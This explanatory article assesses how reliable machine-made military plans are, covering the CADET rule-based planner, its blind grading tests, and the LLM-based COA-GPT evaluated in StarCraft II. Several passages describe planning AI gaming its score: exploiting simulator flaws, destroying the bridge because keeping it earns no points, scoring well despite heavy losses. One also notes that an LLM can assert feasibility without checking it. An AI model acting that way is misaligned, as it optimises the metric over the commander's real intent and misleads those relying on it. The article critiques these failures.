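# AI in military planning and command, and how far machine-made plans can be relied on

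## How military plans are made and how a machine can make one

Military planning turns a task for an armed force into instructions that its parts can carry out together. Officers on a commander's staff have long done this with maps, tables and fixed procedures. Armed forces now use software for some of this work, including drafting plans, comparing options, estimating what an enemy may do and, in some trials, directing robots. A decision-support system is a program that offers predictions, options or recommendations to a person, who then decides. How far a commander can rely on such a program's plans depends on how it makes them and on what a plan has to do once the fighting starts.

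Planning is one part of command and control (C2), which covers both the authority to direct forces and the people, procedures and systems through which commanders exercise it. *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the two terms. Command is making decisions and ordering action, and it carries responsibility. Control is monitoring and steering what follows, through direction, feedback and communication. The U.S. Army manual *Mission Command* (2019) adds a rule that matters for software: commanders may delegate authority, but they stay responsible for what the people they delegate to do.

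### From a mission to an order

A US Army staff plans using the military decision-making process (MDMP), which begins with a mission from the headquarters above and ends with an order to the units below. Its central product is the course of action (COA), an outline of one way to carry out the mission that states who does what, where, when and why. The Army's *Staff Organization and Operations*, since replaced by later manuals, lists seven steps: receipt of mission, mission analysis, COA development, COA analysis, COA comparison, COA approval and orders production. McDowell and colleagues still count seven.

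In an invented example, a brigade of 4,000 soldiers in three battalions is on the south bank of a river. At 13:00 its division orders it to seize a crossing by 06:00 the next morning, so that the rest of the division can drive north and reach a railway junction before enemy reinforcements do. A road bridge crosses the river in front of the brigade, and an enemy battalion holds the far end. An unguarded ford is ten kilometers to the east. The enemy also has artillery behind the hills and a tank company in reserve, an hour's drive from either crossing. The brigade carries one floating bridge on trucks.

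When the staff receives the mission, it works out how much time it has and sends the battalions a warning order. According to the Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process* (2015), a handbook for junior leaders, this first warning order gives at least the type of operation, the general location, an initial timeline and any movement that must start at once. The staff then begins mission analysis, in which it studies the division's order, the ground and the enemy, and lists the tasks that the order states or implies. Here the order is to "seize a crossing", which implies that the crossing must still be able to carry a lot of traffic afterwards.

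In the third step the staff drafts three COAs. Under the bridge plan, two battalions storm the road bridge at 03:00 behind an artillery barrage. Under the ford plan, the 1st Battalion feigns an attack at the bridge while the 2nd crosses the ford in the dark, drives along the north bank and takes the bridge from behind. Under the pontoon plan, the force leaves the road bridge alone and lays the floating bridge across the river to the west, under smoke. The 3rd Battalion stays in reserve in all three. The Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process* gives five tests for a COA. It should be feasible with the available time, space and resources, acceptable in its cost, suitable to the task and purpose, distinguishable from the other COAs, and complete.

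Soldiers call COA analysis wargaming. The staff walks through each COA step by step. The brigade acts, an officer playing the enemy reacts, and the staff looks for a counteraction. In the ford plan, the 2nd Battalion enters the water at 01:00 and the enemy's guns open fire on it. The brigade's radar locates those guns, but its own artillery can fire back only if it has stopped shelling the bridge by then and has ammunition left. So the staff writes down a time for the brigade's artillery to switch targets and a delivery of shells. Kott, Budd and colleagues (2016), in *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations*, say this step usually takes a small team two to eight hours and is the most time-consuming part of the MDMP.

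Next the staff compares the COAs against criteria the commander has set, and the commander picks one. In the Marine Corps University's *4-58 COA Eval Criteria*, a training script, a commander names tempo, risk, supply, political considerations, the effect on the enemy's main sources of strength and the likely casualties. The bridge plan is quick and simple, but it would lead to the most deaths, and the defenders may blow up the bridge when they see the assault coming. The pontoon plan avoids both dangers but depends on a single floating bridge with no spare. The commander chooses the ford plan.

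The staff records the wargame in a synchronization matrix, a table with time across the top and functions down the side. For the ford plan a much simplified one would look like this:

| | 23:00–01:00 | 01:00–02:30 | 02:30–04:30 | 04:30–06:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maneuver | 1st Battalion feigns an attack at the bridge; 2nd drives to the ford | 2nd crosses the ford | 2nd drives along the north bank | 2nd takes the bridge from the north by 05:30 |
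| Artillery | Shells the trenches near the bridge | Answers enemy guns | Answers enemy guns; from 04:00 shells the trenches again | Fires on the road from the north |
| Intelligence | Drone watches the ford | Radar locates enemy guns | Drone follows the enemy tanks | Drone follows the enemy tanks |
| Engineers | Mark the way to the ford | Guide vehicles through the water | Follow 2nd Battalion | Remove explosives from the bridge |
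| Supply | Brings shells to the guns | Brings shells to the guns | Moves fuel toward the bridge | Refuels 1st Battalion |

The staff uses the matrix and the chosen COA to write the operation order, which gives each battalion its task and the reason for it. Kott and colleagues warn against reading the matrix as a script for the battle, even though it looks like a timetable. The staff wargames to find out whether a COA can work, what range of actions to expect, and at which points the units depend on one another.

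### Commander's intent and mission command

An order therefore gives both the tasks and the commander's intent, which is a short statement of the operation's purpose and the end state the commander wants. The intent lets subordinates act sensibly when the plan fails. The Center for Army Lessons Learned also includes the key tasks in the intent. For the river, the purpose might be to open the road to the railway junction for the division. The key tasks would be to take the bridge undamaged and keep enemy guns off it, and the end state would be that the division's vehicles are crossing by 06:00.

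Suppose the 2nd Battalion reaches the ford and finds it flooded, and the defenders have left the bridge to look for the brigade elsewhere. The timetable is now useless, but a battalion commander who also knows the intent can turn around and take the bridge without waiting for instructions.

Under mission command, commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and leave them to decide how. The U.S. Army traces the doctrine to nineteenth-century Prussia, where a commander gave a subordinate a goal, resources and a time limit, and expected him to depart from earlier instructions if the situation called for it. The Army's manual bases the doctrine on the view that no plan can cover every possibility and that the officer on the spot often sees more than headquarters does. It also calls for leaders to understand the intent of the commander two levels above them. This is a demanding standard for planning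 software, because even a correctly completed planning matrix gives battalions only part of what they need.

### Three ways for software to produce a plan

The oldest of the three methods copies the staff's procedure. Programmers interview experienced planners and store what they learn as rules for breaking a large task into smaller ones, which the program then schedules. Kott and colleagues describe such a system, the Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool (CADET), built for Army brigades and divisions. CADET starts at the wargaming step. The user enters the course of action as 2 to 20 high-level tasks, along with the units on both sides, a network of passable routes, the expected enemy activities and the intended order of events. CADET returns a synchronization matrix of up to 500 actions.

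The planner expands the plan in rounds. In each round it picks the most important and most constrained tasks, applies the stored rules to them and adds 10 to 20 new activities, about 5 percent of the finished plan. It finds routes for these, estimates losses and supplies, and assigns units and times before starting the next round, because a unit's route affects when it arrives, and its arrival time affects what it must do there.

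The timing works by intersecting intervals. Say the attack on the bridge may start between 04:00 and 05:00, and the guns must open fire at least 30 minutes and at most 2 hours before it. Then the guns must start somewhere between 02:00 (two hours before the earliest attack) and 04:30 (half an hour before the latest). If they are busy with enemy artillery until 03:30, only the overlap remains:

[02:00, 04:30] ∩ [03:30, 06:00] = [03:30, 04:30]

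If the guns are not free until 04:45, there is no overlap and the plan contains a conflict. CADET usually finishes the plan, highlights the conflict and leaves the user to deal with it, instead of going back to try other choices. This is because officers often knew ways around a conflict that were not in the rules, or decided to accept the risk.

Rules also add possible enemy actions to the plan. For example, when one unit has to pass through another's lines, a rule checks for enemy guns in range and, if there are any, adds a hypothetical bombardment. Another rule then adds the tasks of locating the guns and firing back. The sequence stops there because CADET's designers judged that a fourth move would be too uncertain to be worth planning.

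Such a program can guarantee that it has checked every constraint it has been given, which is a good indication that the plan is technically possible if the data are right. It can't guarantee that the plan is a good one. Kott and colleagues do not claim that CADET's plans are the best available, and they note that the result depends heavily on the course of action the commander enters. Failures come from missing or poor rules. If nobody wrote a rule for a situation, the program leaves a gap in the plan without warning. If a rule gives the enemy a foolish reaction, much of the plan will be preparation for something an intelligent enemy would never do.

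A program can also search for a plan itself if it has a model of the world, a list of permitted moves and a score. In classical planning, each action leads from one state of the world to another, and the program searches for a chain of actions that ends in the goal. Game-theoretic methods do the same for two sides, each of which picks its best move against the other. A program can also learn by trial in a simulator instead of searching systematically. It plays the battle many thousands of times and shifts toward the choices that scored well. All these methods can find a plan that no officer would have thought of. McDowell and colleagues cite a related proposal to do wargaming calculations earlier, during COA development, so that software compares many options before a staff has settled on three.

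Kott and colleagues considered search for CADET but rejected it for three reasons. First, there are too many possible plans to search in full. If six units of the brigade each have five choices every half hour from 23:00 to 06:00, there are 5<sup>84</sup> possible plans, more than 10<sup>58</sup>, without counting the enemy's moves. Programs deal with this by simplifying the model or searching only some of the plans. Second, the game-theoretic methods of the time handled movement and shooting well, but not tasks such as coordination between units. Third, it is hard to make a method that generates its own strategy follow the one the commander has already chosen.

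A search that covers a whole model can prove that no other plan in that model would score higher. Learning by trial usually cannot prove this, though it can handle far larger models. Neither method can show that a plan would work at the real river. The typical failure is a plan that exploits a flaw in the simulator or a gap in the score. For example, if the brigade's score counts only enemy losses, its own losses and control of the north bank at 06:00, a plan that uses artillery to destroy both the defenders and the bridge can score very well, because the score does not include keeping the bridge intact.

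The third method is to have a large language model (LLM), a model trained to predict text, write the plan. The input is in ordinary language and might include the division's order, a list of units, a description of the ground and perhaps some pages of doctrine. No one has to write rules for river crossings or build a simulator, and the commander's intent can be entered as the commander phrased it. McDowell and colleagues imagine officers correcting a machine's COA in conversation, for example by telling the machine to approach from the other side to stay out of sight. This would be difficult with rule-based programs, which accept only the tasks and relations that their designers foresaw.

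An LLM by itself guarantees nothing about the plan it writes. It produces words that are likely to follow the words before them. It may get the sums right, but it can write a convincing paragraph without doing them. The typical failure is a fluent order that cannot be carried out because it puts a battalion in two places at 02:30, relies on a second floating bridge that the brigade does not own, or allows 20 minutes for a march of 12 kilometers. How often this happens depends on the model and can be determined only by testing. Developers can reduce the problem by setting the model up as an agent, which carries out a chain of steps using software tools such as route finders, schedulers and older-style simulators. Any guarantee then comes from those tools and covers only what they check.

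### What it would mean for a plan to be reliable

People who ask whether a machine's plans are reliable may mean any of four things, and a plan can do well on one and badly on another.

A plan is viable if the available forces could carry it out with the time, space and supplies they have. Marine planners call this "feasible." (The U.S. Army's *Risk-Decision Methodology* uses "viable" more broadly, for a course of action that also passes tests such as suitability.) The ford plan is viable. The 2nd Battalion needs two hours to reach the ford, an hour and a half to cross, two hours to drive to the bridge and one hour to take it. If it starts at 23:00, it finishes at 05:30, with half an hour to spare. Software is well suited to checking this, although the result can be no more accurate than the estimate of how fast vehicles move at night. A plan that fails the check may still work. If the software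 calculates that the battalion is short of fuel, the commander may know a neighboring unit that will lend some.

A viable plan can still fail if something unexpected happens or the enemy reacts. The ford plan has four consecutive stages. If each has a 90 percent chance of running to time, independently of the others, and any serious delay uses up the spare half hour, then the brigade has a 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or about 66 percent, chance of meeting its deadline. That estimate covers only chance delays, not the enemy's response. A defender who hears engines in the east will send the tank company to the ford while half the battalion has yet to cross. A more robust plan would include what doctrine calls a branch, an option prepared in advance for such an event. The 3rd Battalion could wait near the bridge, ready to storm it as soon as the tanks leave for the ford, but the brigade would then have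 to give up its reserve.

A plan must also serve the commander's intent. In a fourth COA, the brigade takes the unguarded ford by 02:30, digs in around it with all three battalions and stops. The plan is viable with hours to spare, would survive almost anything the enemy could do with one battalion and a company of tanks, and follows the exact wording of the order. But the soft riverbed will turn to mud after about a hundred vehicles, and the division has thousands, so the plan would not open the road to the junction. A check of times and distances for the brigade alone would still pass it, and so would a simulator that scored possession of a crossing. The Marine planners judge suitability separately from feasibility because of cases like this.

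Finally, a staff may ask whether the same input gives the same advice. A rule-based program without random steps returns the same plan every time. Language models usually choose among likely next words partly by chance, so one of them may recommend the ford plan at 15:00 and the bridge plan at 15:01 in response to an identical request. Both plans may be sound, and the variety may help a staff that wants three different COAs, but the staff cannot treat either recommendation as a considered judgment that one plan is better than the other. A harder test rewords the request without changing its meaning. Even a consistent program can give bad advice. The rule-based program will keep recommending the ford when the river is in flood if nobody has entered the flood. Consistency may also help the enemy, and some of the officers whom Kott and colleagues interviewed feared that an opponent could predict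 a computer's plans.

Even with good answers to all four questions, the people who receive the advice can still misjudge it. Vestner (2023), in *From Strategy to Orders*, a legal and policy study of military AI, identifies the interaction between human operators and the system as the core issue. Operators can make two opposite errors. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, as when a tired staff officer passes on the ford plan without checking the water level. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's output although it is at least as reliable as the alternative, as when the same officer throws out a sound plan because a computer made it and spends four hours making a worse one by hand.

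## The CADET experiments, in which officers graded machine plans blind

The developers of CADET, the rule-based tool that turns an outline COA into a synchronization matrix, had officers grade machine and staff plans without telling them which was which. Some officers distrust computers and others trust them too readily, so knowing the source of a plan would bias their grades. Ground, Kott and Budd (2016), in *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations*, date the start of the tool's development to 1996. The grading tests are nearly as old, since Ground, Kott and Budd (2002) reported in *A Knowledge-Based Tool for Planning of Military Operations* that CADET compared favorably with human planners.

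Automated military planners existed before CADET. SIPE-2 could break large tasks into smaller ones, but it was only loosely connected to a scheduler and had no built-in way to reason about an enemy. The Adversarial Planner looked for enemy moves that would make one of its own actions impossible, but it did not schedule units and supplies. FOX-GA generated outline courses of action, the step before CADET's. Forbus, Usher and Chapman write in *Sketching for Military Courses of Action Diagrams* that military users had generally not accepted such software, and that the officers they spoke to complained about using mice and menus for work they would naturally do by sketching.

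### How CADET filled in a plan

CADET took about 20 seconds on an ordinary laptop to expand an outline course of action (COA) into a full plan. Kott and colleagues wanted planners to be able to change one entry and see the rest of the plan recalculated, as in a spreadsheet. CADET built the plan in small rounds, and its developers found that much larger or much smaller rounds gave worse plans.

Suppose the brigade in the river example wants its artillery to scatter mines across the road that the enemy's tanks would take to the ford. CADET has a stored procedure for this task. It looks first for guns that the division has provided and then for guns belonging to the main attack. It predicts where those guns will be at the earliest time the task could start, and finds the nearest position from which they can reach the road. If they are not already there, it adds a move. If they are short of fuel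 or shells, it also adds a resupply, which must end no more than 30 minutes before the move begins. The route comes from Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the cheapest path through a network, where "cheap" here means safe and easy to drive. The procedure then works out how long the firing will take:

duration = (aiming points × shells per aiming point) ÷ (guns × shells per gun per minute)

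Firing 16 shells at each of 6 aiming points, with 8 guns that each fire 1.5 shells a minute, takes 96 ÷ 12 = 8 minutes. The scheduler tries start times from the earliest to the latest and takes the first one at which the guns are free. If it finds none, it tries the next artillery unit. After scheduling the task, it deducts the shells and fuel, which leaves less for later tasks. Kott and colleagues had planned a more sophisticated scheduler but chose this one because it was fast and users found its results easier to understand.

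Losses depend on the relative strength of the two sides. Let r be the defender's strength, adjusted for terrain and posture (such as whether the troops are dug in), divided by the attacker's strength. For an attack, CADET calculates the fraction of soldiers that each side loses as

attacker's losses = K × a × r<sup>0.41</sup>

defender's losses = K × d × r<sup>−0.41</sup>

where K is a constant and a and d depend on each side's posture. If the attacker doubles its force, r halves. The fraction of attackers lost then falls by about 25 percent, and the fraction of defenders lost rises by about 33 percent.

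The formula is based on T. N. Dupuy's work on forecasting battle casualties. According to Ground and colleagues, Dupuy's original version gave results users did not expect, so the developers changed the equations and coefficients to match the judgment of panels of serving and retired officers. CADET's casualty figures are therefore estimates of what experienced officers would estimate. They may also be accurate for real battles, but an officer who finds them plausible has not independently confirmed them.

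The software is more reliable at arithmetic that staffs tend to skip. Ground and colleagues say the common errors in manual COA analysis are leaving resources idle, assigning support from units that are out of range, and giving one unit too many tasks. Planners also tended to forget the time drones spend on the ground. Suppose a drone can watch the ford for two hours, needs one hour to fly there and back, and then needs three hours of refueling and maintenance. Each drone covers two hours in every six, so the brigade needs three drones for continuous coverage. A planner who forgot the refueling and maintenance would think two were enough.

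CADET's treatment of the enemy is simpler than its output suggests. Under its action-reaction-counteraction rule, CADET can schedule a stored enemy reaction before the action that prompts it. When one unit is due to pass through another's lines, CADET schedules a possible enemy bombardment to start 15 to 30 minutes earlier, and has the brigade's guns start firing back at the same moment as the bombardment. On the finished matrix, this looks like planning several moves ahead, an impression that Kott and Ownby (2015), in *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning*, call "largely an illusion." CADET works backward from the key events that the human entered, without playing out alternative moves. It has no rules about deception, fear or confusion among commanders. In 2004, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) started another program, RAID, to work on anticipating enemy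 actions.

The designers deliberately left the strategy to the human. They wanted to speed up COA analysis, and other researchers were already working on software to invent COAs. Kott and colleagues also wanted officers to be able to follow how the plan came about, and they doubted that users would be comfortable with how the Adversarial Planner found countermoves, which users might not be able to trace. They hoped that a commander who spent less time on calculation would have more time for strategy. The Army's staff college has since tried language models for COA analysis, according to Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026).

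### The blind test

Kott and colleagues took five scenarios from recent US Army exercises. All five were brigade attacks, but they differed in terrain, forces, enemy and scheme of maneuver. For each scenario, they found the COA sketch the exercise staff had worked from and the synchronization matrix the staff had written by hand. They gave the same COAs to CADET without adjusting its rules to suit them. A retired Army officer, standing in for the user, then reviewed each machine plan and changed or deleted 2 to 3 percent of its entries.

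The researchers prepared every plan in two styles, one that looked human and one that looked machine-made, without changing the military content. They typed out each staff's matrix once as it stood and once with corrected spelling and standardized terms and abbreviations. They kept one copy of each CADET matrix in its original style and added some common spelling mistakes and inconsistent abbreviations to the other. Five scenarios, two sources and two styles made 20 packages, each with a sketch, a written statement of the COA, a matrix and a questionnaire.

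The nine judges were Army and Marine officers, mainly colonels and lieutenant colonels, and all but two were on active duty. Each judge graded four randomly assigned packages, no two from the same scenario. The judges gave one grade from 1 to 10 for correctness and feasibility and another for completeness and thoroughness. A third grade compared the plan with the Army's usual work, from "much worse" to "much better." The instructions defined a grade of 5 as typical quality.

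CADET's plans averaged 4.2 and the human staffs' plans 4.4, with a standard deviation of about 2.0. According to Ground and colleagues, CADET's average was higher in two scenarios, lower in two, and exactly tied in the fifth. Both overall averages are below 5, so the judges thought both kinds of plan were slightly worse than what they normally saw.

Judges often disagreed about the same plan. The disguise could not hide the size of CADET's matrices, and some judges strongly disliked them for being so large and detailed. Their comments suggest that they took the matrices for the work of human staff officers who were wasting their time on detail.

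### How strong the evidence of equal quality is

Kott and colleagues call the difference between 4.2 and 4.4 statistically insignificant, and conclude that CADET saved time without loss of quality. The first claim is correct, but it doesn't establish the second. Nine judges with four packages each makes 36 gradings, or about 18 for each side. If the gradings were independent, the standard error of the difference is

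2.0 × √(1/18 + 1/18) ≈ 0.67

and the 95 percent interval extends about 1.3 points either way. The data are therefore compatible with CADET being 1.5 points worse than the human staffs, or 1.1 points better. A gap of 1.5 points would matter a great deal to a brigade. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of one point, the researchers would have needed about 63 gradings a side, or 32 judges at four packages each.

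The gradings were probably not independent either. A strict judge was likely to be strict in all four of their gradings, and the 18 gradings on each side covered only five plans. The uncertainty about how CADET would do in a sixth battle is therefore probably larger than the interval indicates.

The results for the separate styles are also interesting. Kott and colleagues report 3.9 for the undisguised human plans, 4.4 for the undisguised CADET plans, and a range of 3.9 to 5.0 across all four sets. If the sets carried equal weight, the other two averages follow approximately:

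| | Looked human-made | Looked machine-made |
|---|---|---|
| Human staffs | 3.9 | about 5.0 |
| CADET, lightly edited | about 4.0 | 4.4 |

The human plans scored about a point higher when tidied up. Plans that looked machine-made averaged about 0.7 points more than plans that looked human-made, a bigger gap than the 0.2 points between the human staffs and CADET. With so few gradings, chance could explain all of these differences. Still, the table fits the researchers' remark that they found no bias against computerized-looking plans. It also weakens their comparison of the undisguised sets, where CADET leads by half a point, because the human plans in those sets still had their spelling mistakes. Among the tidy plans, the humans lead by about 0.6 points.

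The experiments did not test CADET working by itself. CADET and the human staffs both started from COAs that people had devised, so the grades don't show whether CADET could choose a good strategy. An experienced officer had also checked the content of CADET's plans, while the researchers changed only the style of the human ones. He changed very little, but a few entries can decide whether a plan works. In a plan of 500 actions, 2 percent is 10 actions, and deleting a single barrage that would have landed on the brigade's own 2nd Battalion might be the most valuable correction in the matrix.

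Finally, nobody carried out any of the plans, even in a simulation. A colonel reading a matrix can see that a battalion has no fuel delivery or that two tasks clash, so the test is reasonable evidence about whether a plan is viable, but much weaker evidence about how it would hold up against an enemy. Kott and Ownby report that the judges never felt CADET's plans gave too little attention to the enemy. Since CADET did not look ahead, this mostly shows that experienced officers could not tell stored reactions from real anticipation by reading the plan.

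The saving in time is more convincing than the claim of equal quality, although the researchers overstate it. CADET ran for less than 2 minutes per plan and the retired officer spent about 20 minutes on review, about 0.4 person-hours in all. Kott and colleagues had no records for the human staffs, but people who knew such exercises estimated four or five officers for three or four hours, or about 16 person-hours. By these figures, the staff would have its matrix roughly ten times sooner, with a 40-fold reduction in labor. Kott and colleagues put the reduction in labor at "almost two orders of magnitude," which would be nearly 100-fold. They also left out the time for entering the COA, because they expected future headquarters to send it in digital form. If entering it took one officer half an hour, the reduction would drop to about 18-fold. The saving also applies to only one step of planning.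 In a later Air Force framework, according to Breaking Defense (2026), generating COAs is one of 13 steps to an executable plan.

### The trial at Fort Leavenworth

In a second experiment, officers had to produce a plan themselves using CADET. *AI on the Battlefield* (Rasch, Kott and Forbus, 2002) describes the three-day trial, which an Army laboratory ran at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, under a program for fiscal year 2000. The laboratory linked CADET to one program for drawing a COA and another for writing the COA statement, and named the combined system the Integrated Course of Action Critiquing and Elaboration System (ICCES). The same researchers also discuss ICCES in *Incorporating AI into military decision making* (2003).

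The trial probably involved eight officers, in two groups of four. That figure comes from the report by Rasch and colleagues, which is earlier and much more detailed than the account by Kott and colleagues, which mentions two teams of eight. The officers were majors and lieutenant colonels with 11 to 23 years of service and no technical background. On the first day they had four hours of training, most of it on how to work around the weaknesses of the hastily linked software, including how to avoid crashes. On the second day both groups received the same order from a simulated higher headquarters. One group planned by hand and the other with ICCES. Each had to deliver three COAs and a matrix for the one it thought best. On the third day the groups swapped methods and planned for a new scenario of similar difficulty.

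The officers using ICCES edited about 10 to 15 percent of the matrix entries. The two methods gave roughly the same estimates of how long the mission would take and how many soldiers the brigade would lose. Rasch and colleagues concluded that such tools could shorten COA analysis by several hours. Drawing the COA on the computer might be no faster than drawing it by hand, but the benefit came afterward, when CADET could use the drawing.

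Rasch and colleagues do not claim statistical validity for these results. The groups planned only twice, personalities may have mattered, and the group that started by hand had to remember its training for two days. The similar loss estimates are also weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers got them by wargaming the COAs either by hand or in ICCES, whose developers had tuned its loss formula to agree with officers.

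The laboratory also wanted to know whether such tools would make plans unimaginative and easy for an enemy to predict. Rasch and colleagues found no sign of this, and explained that the officers had drawn the COAs freely, without limits from the software. This is a good answer for the outline of the attack, but it is less reassuring about the details, which came from stored rules. An enemy who learned that the brigade's guns always prepare for the same reaction could exploit this, and two plans made with the software are too few to show whether the danger is real. The researchers also thought that faster analysis could let a staff consider more unusual COAs. This is plausible, but testing it would need a trial with more than one planning session per group.

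### Why officers struggled to read the matrix

The officers had more trouble reading the plan than making it. CADET printed its results as a synchronization matrix, which they found hard to understand even though they had used the format for years. Rasch and colleagues suggest that a matrix may work well as shorthand for one's own thinking but much less well for presenting someone else's.

The river plan shows why this could be so. Its matrix has the artillery shelling the trenches near the bridge until 01:00 and answering enemy guns after that. The officers who wargamed the plan remember the reason for the switch. The 2nd Battalion enters the water at 01:00, they expect the enemy's guns to open fire on it then, and the brigade can't shell the bridge and protect the ford at once. An officer who wasn't there sees only an instruction to change targets, and can't tell whether the guns should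 wait if the battalion is half an hour late. The whole staff is in that position when CADET makes the matrix, because none of them took part in working out the plan.

The size of the matrices is another possible explanation, since CADET's were far more detailed than usual and the users got lost in them. The experiments do not separate the two causes, but researchers could do so by giving officers two matrices of ordinary size, one from CADET and one from a staff they had never met, and asking what each unit should do if a certain event came late. If both were equally hard to use, the problem would lie with reading other people's matrices, and machines would only make it more common. The same problem might also have affected the blind test. The judges had not made any of the plans they graded, so some of their disagreement may have come from reading the same cells differently.

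These difficulties also make the low rate of editing harder to interpret. Rasch and colleagues took it to mean that the officers agreed with the overwhelming majority of the plan. But officers who have trouble understanding a matrix will also leave errors in place because they don't see them, so the editing rate can't be used to tell agreement from automation bias. A better test would be to hide a few serious errors in the plan and count how many the officers find.

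CADET did give users some help in understanding its plans. They could click on a cell to see which unit was involved and where, or expand the plan about ten tasks at a time and watch it take shape. Kott and colleagues observed that users typically stepped through the plan only a few times. Once they knew the tool and trusted its conclusions, they had it produce the whole plan at once, which saved time but meant they no longer saw how the plan was built.

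Rasch and colleagues concluded that a system like ICCES needs to show its plan as an animation. The Modern War Institute describes how a brigade staff at Fort Polk later avoided the problem by having an AI tool draft its order from a transcript of the staff's 20-minute discussion, so the officers were reading a version of what they had just said. Forbus and colleagues built a sketching program in which the planner records the purpose of each task by filling in a form with a verb such as "enable" or "prevent," a unit, an operation and an object. The entry for the guns at 01:00 could be to prevent the enemy's artillery from attacking the 2nd Battalion, which tells an artillery officer to wait if the battalion is late.

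## COA-GPT and the use of language models to draft courses of action

CADET needed an officer to sketch the COA before it could fill in the details. COA-GPT, an experimental program from the US Army Research Laboratory, has a large language model draft the COA as well. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) explains how the program works and tests its plans in a battle inside a computer game. The test used GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model that OpenAI has since replaced several times, so the scores are a poor guide to current models. But most of the test's weaknesses come from the game and the scoring, so a newer model would not remove them.

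### How COA-GPT drafts a plan

Goecks and Waytowich put everything specific to this job in the prompt, the text that the model receives before it starts writing, instead of training the model for it. The opening instructions tell the model that it is a military commander's assistant and allow it two commands. One sends a unit to a point on the map and has it fight any enemy it meets on the way. The other sends a unit after a particular enemy unit. The model must give every friendly unit one command.

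The instructions also include a few sentences of doctrine, which name six forms of maneuver (such as envelopment and frontal attack), four offensive tasks and three defensive ones but don't explain when a commander should choose one over another. Any basis the model has for that choice comes from its general training text.

The staff then adds the mission, a description of the terrain, and a list of the units on both sides with each unit's type and coordinates. In one version of the system, the model also gets a map image. The model returns its COAs in JSON, a text format that other programs can read. Each COA has a name, a command for every unit and an overview. The overview has to explain why the COA is feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable from the others. These are four of the five tests that Marine planners use. The explanation is not a reliable check, because the model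 can write that a plan is feasible without calculating any distances.

The program draws the COA as arrows on a map, the user comments on it in ordinary language, and the model revises it. Once the user approves the plan, the program turns the commands into moves in a simulator and plays the battle several times, so the simulation comes too late to improve the draft.

This format can't specify timing. Each unit follows its command until the battle ends or the staff issues a new COA. In the river example, the staff could tell the guns to attack the trenches or the enemy's artillery, but not to switch from one to the other at 01:00.

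### The battle in StarCraft II

The test scenario, Operation TigerClaw, runs in a modified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, in which units represent tanks, infantry vehicles, artillery and aircraft. An attacking force of 16 units, nine of them armor, must cross a river with four bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. The game's built-in software controls the defenders. They hold fixed positions at the three main crossings and fire at whatever comes within range, while one air unit flies a fixed patrol.

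Goecks and Waytowich compared COA-GPT with published results for two kinds of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by playing many battles. One kind learned without guidance, and the other followed a series of exercises built from a single human demonstration. The researchers also had a human expert play the scenario 15 times with a mouse and keyboard. The expert could give new orders throughout the battle, while COA-GPT gave each unit one order at the start.

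The main measure was a score with four parts:

score = 10 × (units crossing bridges − units retreating back over them + enemy units destroyed − own units lost)

Without human comments, the text-only version of COA-GPT scored higher on average than all the reinforcement learning programs. The version that also received a map image scored about the same as those programs, and higher than them once a human had commented on its plans. The best version had an average score 3.4 percent lower than the human expert's, though the expert's results varied more. But every version of COA-GPT lost more units than the other methods, while destroying about as many enemy units. The expert lost the fewest units and destroyed the most.

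COA-GPT destroyed about as many enemies as the reinforcement learning programs and lost more of its own units, so its higher score must come mainly from getting more units across the bridges. Under this scoring, a plan can easily do well despite heavy losses. A force that gets all 16 units across, destroys 16 enemies and loses 15 of its own units scores 160 + 160 − 150 = 170, the same as a force that gets all 16 across, destroys one enemy and loses none. The rules that Goecks and Waytowich list give no points for seizing the objective, which was the purpose of the mission.

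The COA-GPT paper suggests that the system lost more units because it could not adjust its orders during the battle. This is plausible, and limiting the human expert to one command per unit, as COA-GPT was, could test it. Until then, the comparison mixes the quality of the plan with the quality of control during the battle.

Each version of COA-GPT produced only five COAs, and the simulator played each one ten times. Goecks and Waytowich note that the game is mostly deterministic, so the ten repeats of a plan give nearly the same result and most of the variation comes from differences between the plans. The 50 battles for each version therefore amount to only about five independent observations.

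Every plan received the same two human comments. The first told both friendly air units to attack the enemy's air unit. The second sent the scout to one bridge and split the remaining ground force into two groups, one for each enemy artillery unit. Together, these comments make up most of a plan. The higher scores afterward are good evidence that the model follows instructions, but the tactical idea came from the researchers. Five plans given the same comments will also resemble each other more, which may be why the scores varied less.

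The model knew exactly where every enemy was, and the enemy never responded to the plan as a whole. In this game, the feint in the ford plan would waste a battalion, because the defenders at the bridge would stay there whether or not anyone attacked them. Goecks and Waytowich recognize the problem and want future simulators to give the enemy commander intentions and strategies.

The evidence for COA-GPT's speed is stronger. It drafts a COA in seconds, and a user can finish one in a few minutes. The stronger reinforcement learning method needed 112,000 simulated battles to learn this one scenario. For a new battle, a COA-GPT user only has to describe the new map and forces. But the researchers tested only one scenario, so it is unclear whether the plans for other battles would be any good.

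### Overfitting and opacity

In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025), a major in the Italian Army, uses COA-GPT as a case study of what planning software leaves out. He mainly criticizes the score, which he compares to the body count, the number of enemy dead that the US military used to measure progress in Vietnam. Units exaggerated the figures, and in a later survey only 2 percent of American commanders considered the measure effective. A planner who counts destroyed units may also overlook a maneuver that bypasses the enemy and avoids most of the fighting.

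Gallitelli's second objection concerns overfitting, which happens when a model fits its training examples so closely that it does badly on new cases. He warns of "tactical overfitting," in which the software produces plans that are perfect for the simulated world but fail in the real one. Overfitting in the strict sense is a greater danger for the reinforcement learning programs, which were trained on the TigerClaw map, than for COA-GPT, which was not.

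It could still run into the same problem if a staff uses the simulator to choose among many drafts. Gallitelli counts it as an advantage that such a system can produce dozens of COAs. Suppose a staff has 30 equally good plans, and the simulator misjudges each by a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The top-scoring plan will look about 20 points better than it is, because the staff will have picked the one whose score was most inflated by error. Generating more plans increases this overestimate.

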